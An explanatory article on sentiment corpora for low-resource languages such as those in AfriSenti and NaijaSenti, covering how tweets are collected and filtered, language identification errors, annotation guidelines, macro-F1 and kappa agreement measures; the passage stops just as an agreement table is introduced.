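# Sentiment corpora for low-resource languages: small samples, single sources and dataset documentation

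## Sentiment corpora and what makes a language low-resource

A sentiment corpus is a collection of texts, each labelled with the attitude it expresses, usually positive, negative or neutral. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, use these corpora to train software to recognise opinion and emotion, and to test how well it does so. English has many sentiment corpora, but most languages have none, and many of the rest have only one, containing a few thousand tweets. A published claim about how well software recognises opinion in such a language may therefore rest on one small sample of one kind of writing.

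### The task

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines sentiment as the positive or negative attitude a writer takes toward an object, such as a film or a political candidate. Sentiment classification software assigns each text one label from a short fixed list.

*AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023), a collection of more than 110,000 labelled tweets in 14 African languages, includes some examples with English translations. One in Nigerian Pidgin, "E don tay wey I don dey crush on this fine woman", means that the writer has had a crush on a beautiful woman for a while, and it is labelled positive. In another, in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, the writer asks how to get access to OMN, a broadcaster, and the label is neutral. A third, in Xitsonga, a language of Mozambique and South Africa, ends "Tsika mbangui mpfana e nita ku desprogramara",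 or roughly "Quit drugs dude, they'll mess you up", and is labelled negative. That label is less obvious, because the writer may well mean it kindly and a different reader could have called it neutral advice.

In practice, the labels cover more than opinions about objects. Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues (2022) told the annotators of *NaijaSenti*, a corpus of tweets in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin, to label as positive any expression of support, thanks or success, including relief that someone has not been kidnapped. The negative label covers failure, anger and disappointment as well as criticism, and the neutral label is mostly for factual tweets such as news.

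### From texts to a score

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps to build a Setswana corpus, described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. They collected tweets from 2021 and 2022 and had three native speakers label 3,565 of them. When at least two speakers agreed, their label became the gold label, the answer used to score software. The team then dropped the few tweets that were mixed, unintelligible or given a different label by each speaker, which left 520 positive, 1,445 negative and 1,489 neutral tweets.

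Researchers then divide the corpus into training, development and test sets. The software learns from the training set. Developers use the development set to choose between versions of the software, such as two with different learning speeds, and hold back the test set until the end, when they use it to calculate the published score. They keep the sets separate because software can do well on texts it has already seen by memorising them, and because a developer who tries twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on some set of texts has partly fitted the system to those texts. The Setswana team put 80% of the tweets in the training set and 10% in each of the others, keeping the same mix of labels in all three. That leaves a test set of about 345 tweets, of which about 52 are positive. *NaijaSenti* used 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing.

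Each team drew its test tweets from the same pool as its training tweets. The resulting score estimates how well the software would label more tweets from that pool, but not how well it would label other kinds of text.

Training usually starts from a pretrained language model, a program that has already processed a large quantity of unlabelled text, typically by predicting words that its developers had hidden. One common choice, mBERT, learned this way from text in 104 languages. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on labelled examples of one task. *NaijaSenti* added a small classification layer on top of mBERT, ran the labelled tweets through it repeatedly, and adjusted the model's 172 million internal numbers to bring its answers closer to the gold labels. The idea is that most of the knowledge of language comes from pretraining and the labelled tweets mainly teach the task, which is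 why a few thousand of them can be useful.

They do seem to be necessary. Abdulmumin and colleagues first tested three pretrained models without any Setswana labels, by having each model fill a blank in a template sentence with a sentiment word. Scores ranged from 8.7 to 20.6 out of 100. After fine-tuning they ranged from 49.0 to 53.6. (A large chatbot-style model can also label text from written instructions alone, with no fine-tuning, but measuring it still takes a labelled test set.)

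### Accuracy and macro-F1

Those Setswana scores are macro-F1, one of two measures common in this literature. The other is accuracy, the share of texts the system labelled correctly. The two can differ widely when the classes are of very different sizes.

Macro-F1 starts from two questions about each class. Precision is the share of the texts the system put in the class that belong there. Recall is the share of the texts that belong in the class that the system found. F1 combines them:

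F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for a class is twice the number of texts correctly assigned to that class, divided by the number the system assigned to the class plus the number that belong to it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so a class with ten texts counts as much as a class with a thousand.

In a hypothetical sample of ten tweets, seven are neutral, two are negative and one is positive. System A labels every tweet neutral, which makes it useless. System B labels five of the neutral tweets correctly, one as negative and one as positive. It labels one of the negative tweets correctly and the other as neutral, and it labels the positive tweet correctly.

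| Class | Tweets in class | A: assigned | A: correct | A: F1 | B: assigned | B: correct | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7 | 10 | 7 | 0.82 | 6 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Negative | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Positive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| **Accuracy** | | | | **0.70** | | | **0.70** |
| **Macro-F1** | | | | **0.27** | | | **0.65** |

On the neutral class, B has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 5/7, so its F1 is 10/13, or 0.77. Both systems have the same accuracy, seven tweets out of ten, but their macro-F1 scores are far apart because A never finds a negative or positive tweet, and those are presumably the ones users of a sentiment system want to find.

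Macro-F1 has its own drawback, because it depends heavily on the rarest class. If B had labelled the one positive tweet neutral, its accuracy would have dropped from 0.70 to 0.60, but its macro-F1 would have dropped from 0.65 to 0.40.

Similar gaps turn up in real corpora. For the Pidgin part of *NaijaSenti*, Muhammad and colleagues calculated that a system that always gives the most common label would score 56.0 on micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each text has exactly one label, and 40.2 on weighted F1, which averages the classes in proportion to their size. They do not give macro-F1, but by the same arithmetic it would be about 24. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to know which measure each used, and this isn't always clear. *AfriSenti* labels its per-language results as accuracy in the caption but discusses the same numbers as F1 points.

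With the Setswana label distribution, a system that always predicted "neutral" would get about 43% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 20. The best fine-tuned model got 56.7% and 53.6, which is a real improvement but still far from reliable.

### What "low-resource" means

NLP researchers describe all the languages in these examples as low-resource, but they have no agreed definition of the term. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) examines what people mean by it. Nigatu and colleagues searched for papers that used the term or "under-resource", excluded those that used it only for a task with little data or for a shortage created by discarding data, and read a random sample of 150 that studied actual low-resource languages. The reasons authors gave or implied for calling a language low-resource fell into four categories.

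Nigatu and colleagues group the reasons a language is low-resource into four kinds. Some are socio-political. A government, school system or press may not use the language, or its speakers may have no money to pay for data collection. Others concern human and digital resources, such as how many speakers, linguists and NLP researchers the language has, and whether its speakers have devices and write online. A third group concerns artifacts people have produced, such as grammars, datasets, software and trained models. The last is agency, or how much say the speakers have in what gets built. In one project they cite, a team recorded 24 hours of speech in Kanien'kéha, an Indigenous language of North America. Members of the community said it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had since died. The project followed their wishes, and the finished corpus came to under three and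 a half hours.

The headings affect one another, and languages that look alike under one can differ under the rest. Cherokee and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic) fall in the same class in a widely used ranking by amount of data. But about 2,000 of some 300,000 Cherokee people speak Cherokee, and children no longer normally learn it, while Kalaallisut is the official language of Greenland and is used for teaching in its schools. More digital text would plausibly help Kalaallisut, but Cherokee first needs new speakers, which a larger dataset does not supply.

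A shortage of artifacts limits a sentiment system most directly. In this sense, a language is low-resource if it has few datasets, tools or trained models, however many speakers it has. Lack of labelled data was also the most common data shortage mentioned in the 150 papers.

A language with tens of millions of speakers can still be low-resource, because however much text its speakers produce, a dataset exists only if somebody collects the text, pays for labels and publishes the result. About 77 million people speak Hausa, 46 million Yorùbá and 27 million Igbo, according to *NaijaSenti*. When Muhammad and colleagues gathered tweets for that paper, Twitter's interface for researchers could filter by 70 languages, of which Amharic was the only African one. They list six earlier sentiment datasets for Nigerian languages, five of which were not openly available. Of the four languages in their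 corpus, mBERT's original training had included only Yorùbá.

Worldwide, the number of speakers is also a weak guide to how well resourced a language is. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the datasets, models, tests, grammars and dictionaries available for them. The rank correlation between that score and the number of speakers was 0.456, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their size would predict, which Massoud and Ahmadi attribute to the work of institutions and communities. They also found that NLP papers had applied "low-resource" or a similar label to 1,073 languages, which range from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Tan and Duan (2026) report in *Beyond Catalogue Counts* that two major catalogues list no dataset of any kind for 118 of the 200 most widely spoken languages.

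Some of the shortage comes from how data is classified. One code for Malay, which is assigned a population of roughly 250 million, scores only 24 in *ABAQUS*, largely because researchers file most data from that group of closely related varieties under Indonesian.

### Why sentiment often comes early

Sentiment is among the first tasks for which many of these languages get a labelled dataset. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of NLP for Indian languages, lists sentiment resources that include Telugu news sentences, a first mixed Kannada–English corpus and a Sanskrit corpus, though the list does not prove that sentiment came early. Muhammad and colleagues attribute the recent growth of this work to the relatively large supply of tweets in low-resource languages. Sentiment labelling also takes relatively little work. An annotator needs to know the language and choose from a handful of labels,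 while a translator must write a new sentence for every source sentence and a grammar annotator needs training in linguistics. The three Setswana annotators were undergraduates who practised on 65 tweets before they started.

Researchers can also follow an established method and compare their results with those for better-served languages. On some kinds of clean English text, such as film reviews, classifiers have long reached accuracies of up to 97.5%, and many researchers consider the basic task solved for such text. The best model that Muhammad and colleagues tested for *AfriSenti* had an average score of 67.2 over the 12 languages with training data.

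Jurafsky and Martin mention marketing and politics as uses of sentiment analysis, since companies and campaigns want to know what the public thinks without asking each person. Social scientists and psychologists use sentiment systems on large bodies of text, and one project applied them to what commuters in Kenya, Tanzania and South Africa wrote about public transport. All of these uses combine results from many texts, so some individual mistakes can cancel out, but mistakes that lean in one direction do not. The *AfriSenti* team warn that such systems are unreliable on single texts and sensitive to changes in the kind of text, and say nobody should use theirs for high-stakes decisions about individuals. They also forbid use by state actors without permission, since a government could use sentiment analysis to find and suppress dissent.

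### Small, single-source, undocumented

Anyone using one of these corpora, such as a health ministry tracking Xitsonga complaints about clinics, needs the published score to hold for their own texts. Three common conditions make this less likely.

The corpus may be small. The Xitsonga part of *AfriSenti* has 255 test tweets, and the toy example showed how far a single text in a rare class can move a macro-F1 score. It is unclear whether another 255 tweets, gathered in the same way, would have given the same result or the same ranking of models.

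The corpus may come from a single source. Abdulmumin and colleagues say that Twitter, the source of their Setswana data, over-represents urban, younger and digitally active speakers. Patients' complaints to a clinic come from different people and use different words. Testing on ten thousand tweets would give a very precise estimate of performance on Twitter, but it would not show whether the score holds for any other kind of text.

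A corpus may also lack an adequate record of how it was made. Setswana is an official language in both South Africa and Botswana, and users of the 2026 corpus know that it reflects South African Twitter because its makers documented this. If they had released only the tweets and labels, a user in Botswana could not have told whose Setswana the score described, who had labelled the tweets, or which tweets had been discarded. Users can count the texts in a corpus and sometimes guess the platform from how they look, but they usually cannot work out who wrote and labelled them, and without that information they do not know which other texts the score might apply to.

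## How texts are collected and what each filter removes

The search used to collect texts determines much of what a sentiment corpus can contain. Twitter's language filter covered no African language except Amharic, so Muhammad and colleagues had to find tweets for *AfriSenti* by users' locations and the words they used, then remove unwanted ones. Each step favours some texts and excludes others. Annotators can reject unsuitable tweets but cannot recover suitable ones that were left out earlier, because they never see them.

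### Searching by place

For every language except Algerian Arabic and Oromo, the team searched for tweets using the names of the countries where most speakers live. This misses emigrants and speakers in neighbouring countries. A search limited to Ethiopia found too few Oromo tweets, so the team searched the whole world for that language. The Oromo tweets may therefore come from a different mix of people than the Tigrinya ones, although speakers of both languages live in Ethiopia.

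For the earlier *NaijaSenti* corpus, which supplied the Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Pidgin parts of *AfriSenti*, Muhammad and colleagues used smaller areas, circles with a 25-mile radius in places where one language predominates. A circle drawn in northern Nigeria would exclude a Hausa speaker who has moved to Lagos.

Both teams searched by word as well as by location, because a search for tweets from Lagos returned a mix of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa, Pidgin and English.

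### Searching by word

Stopwords are words, like "the" and "of" in English, that are common in almost any text. Most African languages had no ready-made list of them. *AfriSenti* ranked the words in news and religious texts by frequency, took the top 100 and deleted those that belonged to one kind of text, such as "God" in the religious ones. It then built lists from the top 50 words that the different kinds of text shared. A second method, which maps which words occur together and picks out the most frequent, worked best for Xitsonga. Native speakers checked the lists before use.

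Because stopwords carry no topic or emotion, searching for them probably comes closest to an ordinary sample of tweets. The search probably still loses short outbursts and tweets in slang spelling, because long tweets are more likely to contain a listed word and lists taken from newspapers and scripture contain standard spellings. Neighbouring languages also share stopwords, so when the *NaijaSenti* team searched for the Igbo word "nke", they got Hausa tweets as well.

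Stopword searches also return many neutral tweets, which are of limited use for training a sentiment system. *AfriSenti* therefore also searched with sentiment lexicons, which are lists of positive and negative words. This yields more positive and negative tweets for the same amount of labelling, but the label shares then depend partly on the search, so the share of negative tweets in the corpus is not a reliable estimate of how much of what people write in that language is negative.

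Filtering texts with a sentiment lexicon also favours those that contain explicit sentiment words, such as "terrible". It can miss a patient's complaint about a clinic that reads "here since six, still no doctor". This bias is probably stronger when the lexicon is translated from English, as it was for Kinyarwanda and Xitsonga, because translated words will miss local idioms. Later steps can add to the bias, as when the team excluded many tweets from the Xitsonga and Mozambican Portuguese data because annotators disagreed about sarcasm.

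*NaijaSenti* used a translated English lexicon to find tweets in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and also searched for stopwords together with happy or sad emoji. Neutral tweets make up 57% of the Igbo part of the corpus, 49% of the Yorùbá, 41% of the Hausa and 12% of the Pidgin. These shares do not measure how often speakers of each language write neutral tweets. The translated lexicon cannot explain Pidgin's low share, since Pidgin had none. The published counts combine tweets from every kind of search, so readers cannot tell how much each one contributed.

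*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) provides better evidence on what keyword searches do, though it studies offensive posts rather than sentiment. Such posts normally make up less than 3% of social media, but they are far more common in the three datasets it compares because the datasets' makers searched for them. The more a dataset relied on keywords, the smaller the share of its offensive posts that were actually abusive. Searching for swear words mostly finds swearing, much of which is not an attack on anybody. The same may well happen with sentiment words, though this comparison did not test it.

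Mixing collection methods can limit the bias that filters introduce. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) describes a corpus that combines tweets likely to express sentiment with an unfiltered random sample of everyday conversation. The random sample better represents how people normally write, as long as users of the corpus can tell which tweets belong to it.

The *NaijaSenti* team also collected tweets through hashtags such as #Yorubaday and through news accounts such as BBC Hausa, which they expected to be factual. A few conversations can dominate tweets collected this way. Of the tweets collected through Hausa accounts, 54% came from a conversation involving BBC Hausa and another 14% from one involving a single other account. The team say that limiting the number of tweets per conversation reduces this problem. The neutral tweets from news accounts may also be written in a news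 style, so software trained on them could learn to recognise headlines rather than neutrality and still score well on test tweets from the same accounts.

For Algerian Arabic, native speakers supplied the search terms, which included the local word for "the crowd" and the names of Algerian cities. This finds words that a translated list would miss, but it favours tweets about public events and places. The search also returned tweets in Tunisian, Moroccan and Modern Standard Arabic, which the native speakers deleted by hand.

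### Cleaning, anonymising and deleting

*NaijaSenti* excludes retweets, duplicates and tweets of fewer than three words, because very short tweets may say too little to label. The length filter also removes two-word thanks and one-word insults, which can be among the clearest expressions of feeling. All text is converted to lower case, which removes capitals used for shouting.

To protect privacy, *AfriSenti* replaced every username with the same placeholder and deleted web addresses. This seems reasonable, but it removes information. "Well done @user" reads differently when the user is a friend than when it is a minister who has just resigned, and a comment on a linked article may make little sense without the link.

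The team that collected the Algerian data found many offensive tweets, since people in the region often discuss controversial subjects on Twitter. They removed these tweets to protect the annotators and to keep such material out of a sentiment dataset. Most offensive tweets are presumably negative, so the negative class lost its harshest examples. The remaining tweets include an angry one that calls a news outlet shameful and populist. A system trained on this data may do worse on the most severe abuse, and the test set cannot measure this because the abuse was removed from it too.

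### Mixed languages, two scripts and missing tone marks

Code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one text, is normal on Nigerian Twitter. Of the tweets that the *NaijaSenti* team sorted into mixed and unmixed, 43% of the Igbo, 23% of the Hausa and 19% of the Yorùbá were mixed, usually with English. A filter that admitted only pure Igbo would have removed that 43% and made the corpus less representative of how people write. The team kept mixed tweets and told annotators to mark a tweet as indeterminate only if it was entirely in another language or they could not tell what it meant. This rule was hard to apply to Pidgin, since some tweets that looked like Pidgin turned out to be Nigerian English.

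Some languages are also written in more than one script. People write Moroccan and Algerian Arabic in both Arabic and Latin letters, partly because common devices lacked Arabic keyboards for years. *AfriSenti* contains both scripts for Moroccan Arabic, but only Arabic script for Algerian Arabic and only Ethiopic script for Amharic, which people also write in Latin letters. The published scores for Algerian Arabic and Amharic therefore do not cover text in Latin letters, and the language labels do not indicate this.

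Tweets can also be lost because they lack tone marks. In Yorùbá, the marks distinguish words that are otherwise spelled the same, and many people leave them out online. "Awon omo fo abo" can mean that the children washed the dishes or that they broke them, so it can be positive or negative, and annotators labelled it indeterminate. *NaijaSenti* reports 1,909 indeterminate tweets in Igbo and 1,754 in Yorùbá in its first round of counts, but only 8 in Hausa, and attributes the difference to missing marks. The final corpus has only positive, negative and neutral labels, so it favours tweets whose meaning is clear without marks.

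Many keyboards lack some letters of the Twi alphabet, so people type "c" for "ɔ". A search for the standard spelling of a word will miss these versions unless someone adds them to the search terms.

### How software identifies a language

After the search, both teams still had tweets in the wrong language. Reading every tweet is slow, so researchers use language identification software, which guesses the language of a text. *AfriSenti* used existing tools for Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, including CLD3, a small Google program. Twi and Xitsonga had no such tool, so native speakers labelled 2,000 tweets, and the team fine-tuned a pretrained language model on them to sort the rest.

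As Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenLID-v3*, many of these tools break a text into words and short strings of letters, convert each into a list of numbers, and add the lists together. A final layer turns the total into a score for each language the tool covers, and the tool picks the language with the highest score. This method is fast and works well when languages look different in writing, but it works badly in three situations that are common for low-resource languages.

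Language identification fails most obviously when two languages look alike. *CHALIS* (2026) calls such pairs language cousins and gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. No tool can tell from that sentence alone which language it is in, and tweets are often that short.

To build their Setswana sentiment corpus, Abdulmumin and colleagues ran tweets through AfroLID, a language identification tool for African languages, and kept those with Setswana among the top two guesses. Setswana was only the second guess for 29.7% of the tweets in the final annotated sample, all of which would have been lost if the team had accepted only the top guess. For these tweets, the top guess, mostly the closely related Sepedi, had an average score of 0.756, against 0.134 for Setswana. The scores alone do not show whether AfroLID often mistakes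 Setswana for Sepedi or some Sepedi got into the corpus.

The second situation is when one of two related languages is far more common than the other. Suppose a web crawl contains a million English pages and 100 in Nigerian Pidgin. A tool recognises 95 of the Pidgin pages and wrongly labels one English page in a thousand as Pidgin. The resulting corpus has 95 Pidgin pages and about 1,000 English ones, so less than 9% of it is Pidgin. On a benchmark with 100 pages of each language, the same tool would look almost perfect. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) uses Pidgin and English as its main example of this problem. Fedorova and colleagues report that in that paper's experiments, a model with a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data produced corpora in which the median share of correct text was 5%.

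In the third situation, the text is in a language or script that the tool does not cover, so the tool assigns it to the most similar language on its list. Most of the "Uyghur" text in the 2020 crawl was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the tool had learned those two languages only in Cyrillic. Fedorova and colleagues report that some languages become "trash bins" for computer code, garbled characters and languages the tool does not cover. In one recent corpus, this happened to Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy.

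Language identification is harder on social media. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, attributes the low accuracy of existing tools on African-language posts largely to code-mixing and the use of two scripts. It trained its own identification model, partly on tweets from *AfriSenti*. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) used a separate tool to tell Amharic from Tigrinya, which share a script.

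### Audits of web text

The largest checks on language identification have used unlabelled web text rather than sentiment corpora. They are relevant because sentiment researchers use some of the same tools and fine-tune models whose training data for a language often came from such text. The error rates do not apply directly to a corpus like *AfriSenti*, because native speakers read every tweet and can discard those in the wrong language.

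Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, recruited 51 volunteers from the NLP community to audit 205 language-specific corpora from five public collections. They took a random sample of 100 lines from each corpus, or fewer if the corpus was smaller. One volunteer marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. In the three collections that pair sentences with translations, a line could also be marked as a wrong translation. Some volunteers did not speak the language they were checking and used dictionaries and web searches. On one collection, their judgments of whether a line was usable matched those of proficient speakers 79% of the time on average.

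Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no usable lines in the sample, and in 87 less than half the lines were usable.

| Collection | Corpora checked | Correct lines, each language counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by corpus size | Corpora under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translations) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (translations) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (translations) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
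| OSCAR (single language) | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 (single language) | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The two middle columns help explain why nobody had noticed. English makes up a large part of OSCAR and mC4 and is nearly all correct, so the average over all the text looks fine even though the Shona corpus is largely Kinyarwanda. The totals are not typical of web corpora because the team deliberately focused on the smallest ones and on languages for which they could find speakers. Text in the wrong language was not the main fault overall. In CCAligned, 31% of lines were not language at all, and 9% were in the wrong language.

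Kreutzer and colleagues tried to clean CCAligned by running a better identification tool over the text afterwards. In its noisy corpora, the median share of correct text rose from 14% to 44%, but recall fell by 77.5%. For Lingala, the share rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter removed half the correct sentences and left only about 3,000 sentences in the corpus. For a language with little text to begin with, losing that much may be worse than keeping the noise.

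Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MC2*, audited the Uyghur part of CulturaX, a cleaned combination of mC4 and OSCAR. They checked all 654 source websites by hand, rather than sampling lines, and assigned each document the language of its website. They found that 16% of the text was Kazakh or Arabic, compared with 33% in the Uyghur part of OSCAR itself. (The paper's introduction gives 34% for CulturaX, but the sizes reported before and after correction fit 16%.) Zhang and colleagues point out that such errors can harm research as well as software. If a "Uyghur" corpus contains Kazakh, an experiment on whether a model trained on Uyghur can handle Kazakh gives a misleading answer.

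Collections have since improved for some languages, and some makers now check their own data. *MADLAD-400* (2023) found, mostly from web addresses, that several of its corpora were not in the languages the software had predicted, and renamed or merged them. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a very large web collection, speakers of 23 languages read an average of 348 documents each. They found little text in the wrong language, except that the Bosnian part was mostly Serbian and the Asturian part often contained Spanish. Fedorova and colleagues traced the Bosnian error to a tool that recognized Serbian only in Cyrillic, though many Serbs write in Latin letters.

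*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) used an AI agent to look for systematic faults in 26.5 million Slovak documents, and a native speaker checked samples of what it found. The agent's rules for Czech and mixed Czech–Slovak text flagged only 0.12% and 0.17% of the documents, while a farm of machine-generated pages made up 5.32%. The native speaker's check measured only how often flagged documents were really faulty, so the rules may have missed some Czech text. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) also found little text in the wrong language, with its language check removing 0.21% of Somali documents, but 17% of the Somali text from an earlier HPLT release was exact duplicates.

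About 3.5 million people speak Lombard in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) took 100 examples from each available Lombard corpus, and one native speaker checked them. Only 12% of the *HPLT 3.0* sample was correct, and much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. With only 100 examples, the true share could be between about 7% and 20%, which is still low. The CulturaX sample had no text in the wrong language, but 93% of it was boilerplate, almost all of it bot-written Wikipedia entries on towns and stations. Most of the usable text in these corpora is in Western Lombard, so even correctly labelled text can include almost nothing from Eastern Lombard speakers.

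Fedorova and colleagues added Latin-script Serbian to their language identification tool and tested it on Twitter users from the region. The new version found 31% of the Latin-script Serbian users, with no false positives, while the old one had found none. They also found that accepting a label only when two different tools agreed reduced errors on standard benchmarks, but the tools never agreed on the Twitter users, so this rule would have discarded every Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian user in the test.

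*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identification tools on web text in 109 languages and varieties that native speakers had labelled line by line. Average F1 on the languages each tool covers ranged from 43.5 to 79.3. GlotLID, one of the tools that cover the most languages, scored 96.5 on a benchmark of clean translated text but 68.6 on this one. For many small languages, the tools were trained almost entirely on religious texts, which may partly explain the drop. Chatbot-style models did not solve the problem either. On African languages in a combined set of benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6.

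Even these scores may be too high for the smallest languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing tools to find lines for the volunteers to label, because volunteers could not realistically read random web pages until they came across their own language. Text that none of those tools recognised therefore had little chance of entering the test. Some volunteers found hardly any documents in the language they wanted to label.

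## How texts are labelled and how agreement is measured

After collecting and filtering tweets, a team has people read them and choose labels. Nobody can look up the correct sentiment of a tweet, so the main evidence that the labels are reliable is that several people, working separately, chose the same ones. (Some projects skip this step and take the label from an emoji in the text.)

### Guidelines and practice rounds

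Guidelines define each label and settle cases where two labels could fit, commonly factual reports of something bad. Abdulmumin and colleagues told their Setswana annotators to label such reports neutral, and to use the negative label only when the writer explicitly passes judgment. Under this rule, a tweet reporting that a clinic has closed is neutral, and one calling the closure a disgrace is negative. The *NaijaSenti* guidelines reserve the neutral label for tweets that imply nothing positive or negative, even indirectly, so an annotator following them could well label the report of the closure negative. Two careful teams can therefore label the same sentence differently, and a model trained on one corpus may score badly on the other for that reason alone.

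Both teams also had labels for mixed and indeterminate tweets. A mixed tweet might praise a phone but complain about its camera. In *NaijaSenti*, indeterminate tweets included proverbs and sarcastic remarks whose meaning annotators could only guess.

Annotators usually practise before labelling starts. Muhammad and colleagues recruited three native speakers for each Nigerian language, with a coordinator to supervise them, and ran three practice rounds of 100 tweets. Agreement was poor in the first two rounds, so the team asked the annotators for feedback and moved to a simpler guide. The annotators then labelled tweets in batches of 1,000. After each batch they discussed the tweets that all three had labelled differently, and the team updated the guidelines. This presumably helped with recurring problems, but it also means that the first and last batches followed slightly different rules.

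### Turning several labels into one

In most of the *AfriSenti* datasets, three annotators labelled each tweet and the majority label became the gold label. The *NaijaSenti* team did not trust a simple majority when one annotator chose the opposite sentiment to the other two, so they sent those tweets to an independent annotator.

| Labels from three annotators | Majority vote | *NaijaSenti* rule |
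|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive, positive | Positive | Positive |
| Positive, positive, neutral | Positive | Positive |
| Positive, positive, negative | Positive | Independent annotator decides |
| Positive, neutral, negative | Discard | Discard |

In *AfriSenti*, two annotators labelled each tweet in the three Ethiopian languages, and a more experienced third person then decided the gold label. When the Algerian annotators disagreed because of sarcasm, two more people labelled the tweet, and the team discarded it if they still could not agree on one label.

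Discarding tweets that annotators disagree on removes the ones people find hardest to interpret. *NaijaSenti* also reduced its five labels to three, keeping only tweets with at least two positive, negative or neutral labels. This left 17,243 of 29,837 Pidgin tweets, a loss of 42%, compared with 13% to 16% for the other three languages. The test set also excludes the discarded tweets, so the published scores apply only to tweets on which people could mostly agree, while a user labelling every incoming message has to label the hard ones too.

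### Randolph's and Fleiss's kappa

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is observed agreement (Po), the chance that two randomly chosen annotators of a randomly chosen text gave it the same label. Three annotators form three pairs, so a unanimous tweet scores 1, a two-to-one split scores 1/3, and a three-way split scores 0. If 1,000 tweets include 740 unanimous ones and 204 two-to-one splits, their average score, Po, is (740 + 68) / 1,000, or 0.808.

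Annotators would sometimes agree even if they guessed. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, Pe, and rescaling the result so that 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappas differ in how they define chance. Randolph's free-marginal kappa assumes that someone guessing would pick each of the k available labels equally often, so Pe is 1/k:

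κ = (Po − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With five labels, an observed agreement of 0.808 gives a kappa of (0.808 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.76. With three labels, kappa is (0.808 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.71. Adding two labels that annotators rarely use therefore raises kappa even though observed agreement is unchanged. By Randolph's convention, a kappa from 0.40 up to 0.75 is "intermediate to good" and 0.75 or more is "excellent", so the extra labels also raise the rating here.

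Abdulmumin and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.76 for the Setswana corpus, apparently calculated with five labels. Annotators could choose from all five, but mixed, indeterminate and three-way conflicted tweets together made up less than 3% of the corpus. The reported number of disagreements is too high for a kappa of 0.76 with three labels, but is consistent with five. Using only the three labels that annotators mainly chose would give a kappa of about 0.71.

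Fleiss's kappa estimates chance agreement by squaring each label's share of the annotations and adding the squares. When one label dominates, this estimate is high, so kappa is lower for the same observed agreement. The table compares two hypothetical corpora in which annotators agree equally often.

| Label shares | Observed agreement | Chance agreement (Fleiss) | Fleiss's kappa | Randolph's kappa |
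|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 90% neutral, 5% positive, 5% negative | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

*AfriSenti* uses Randolph's kappa because Fleiss's kappa can be low on unbalanced data even when annotators agree on most texts. But Randolph's kappa can be high even when annotators agree only by chance. If two annotators each labelled a random 90% of tweets neutral without reading them, they would agree on about 82% of the tweets. Fleiss's kappa would be 0, but Randolph's would be 0.72.

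The hate speech collection *AfriHate* measured agreement with Randolph's kappa and found it highest for Kinyarwanda and Twi. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used Cohen's kappa, which also takes the annotators' own label shares into account, and reported 0.79 for Kinyarwanda but only 0.48 for Twi. All three annotators agreed on 80% of the Kinyarwanda tweets and 75% of the Twi ones, but 84% of the Twi tweets have the same label, "abuse". *AfriHate* suggests that agreement was high in these two languages because collectors had picked out only potentially abusive tweets.

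*Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* compares Cohen's kappa with the two-annotator form of Randolph's kappa and one other measure. It recommends first testing whether the annotators use the labels in similar proportions. In all three measures, chance agreement means agreement between annotators who choose labels independently.

Changing the labels can also affect kappa. When two *NaijaSenti* annotators chose positive and the third chose mixed, the team changed the mixed label to positive before calculating three-class agreement. Fleiss's kappa for Pidgin rose from 0.35 to 0.46, and for Hausa from 0.49 to 0.61. Some of that rise comes from rewriting or dropping labels that disagreed. *AfriSenti* then reported 0.60 for a smaller selection of Pidgin tweets, using Randolph's formula. Converting the earlier 0.46 to Randolph's kappa gives roughly 0.53, so about half of the apparent improvement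 comes from the formula.

### Agreement in AfriSenti

The table shows the agreement that Muhammad and colleagues reported for each language and the agreement that Belay and colleagues later calculated from the released individual labels. The two teams often used different selections of tweets, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

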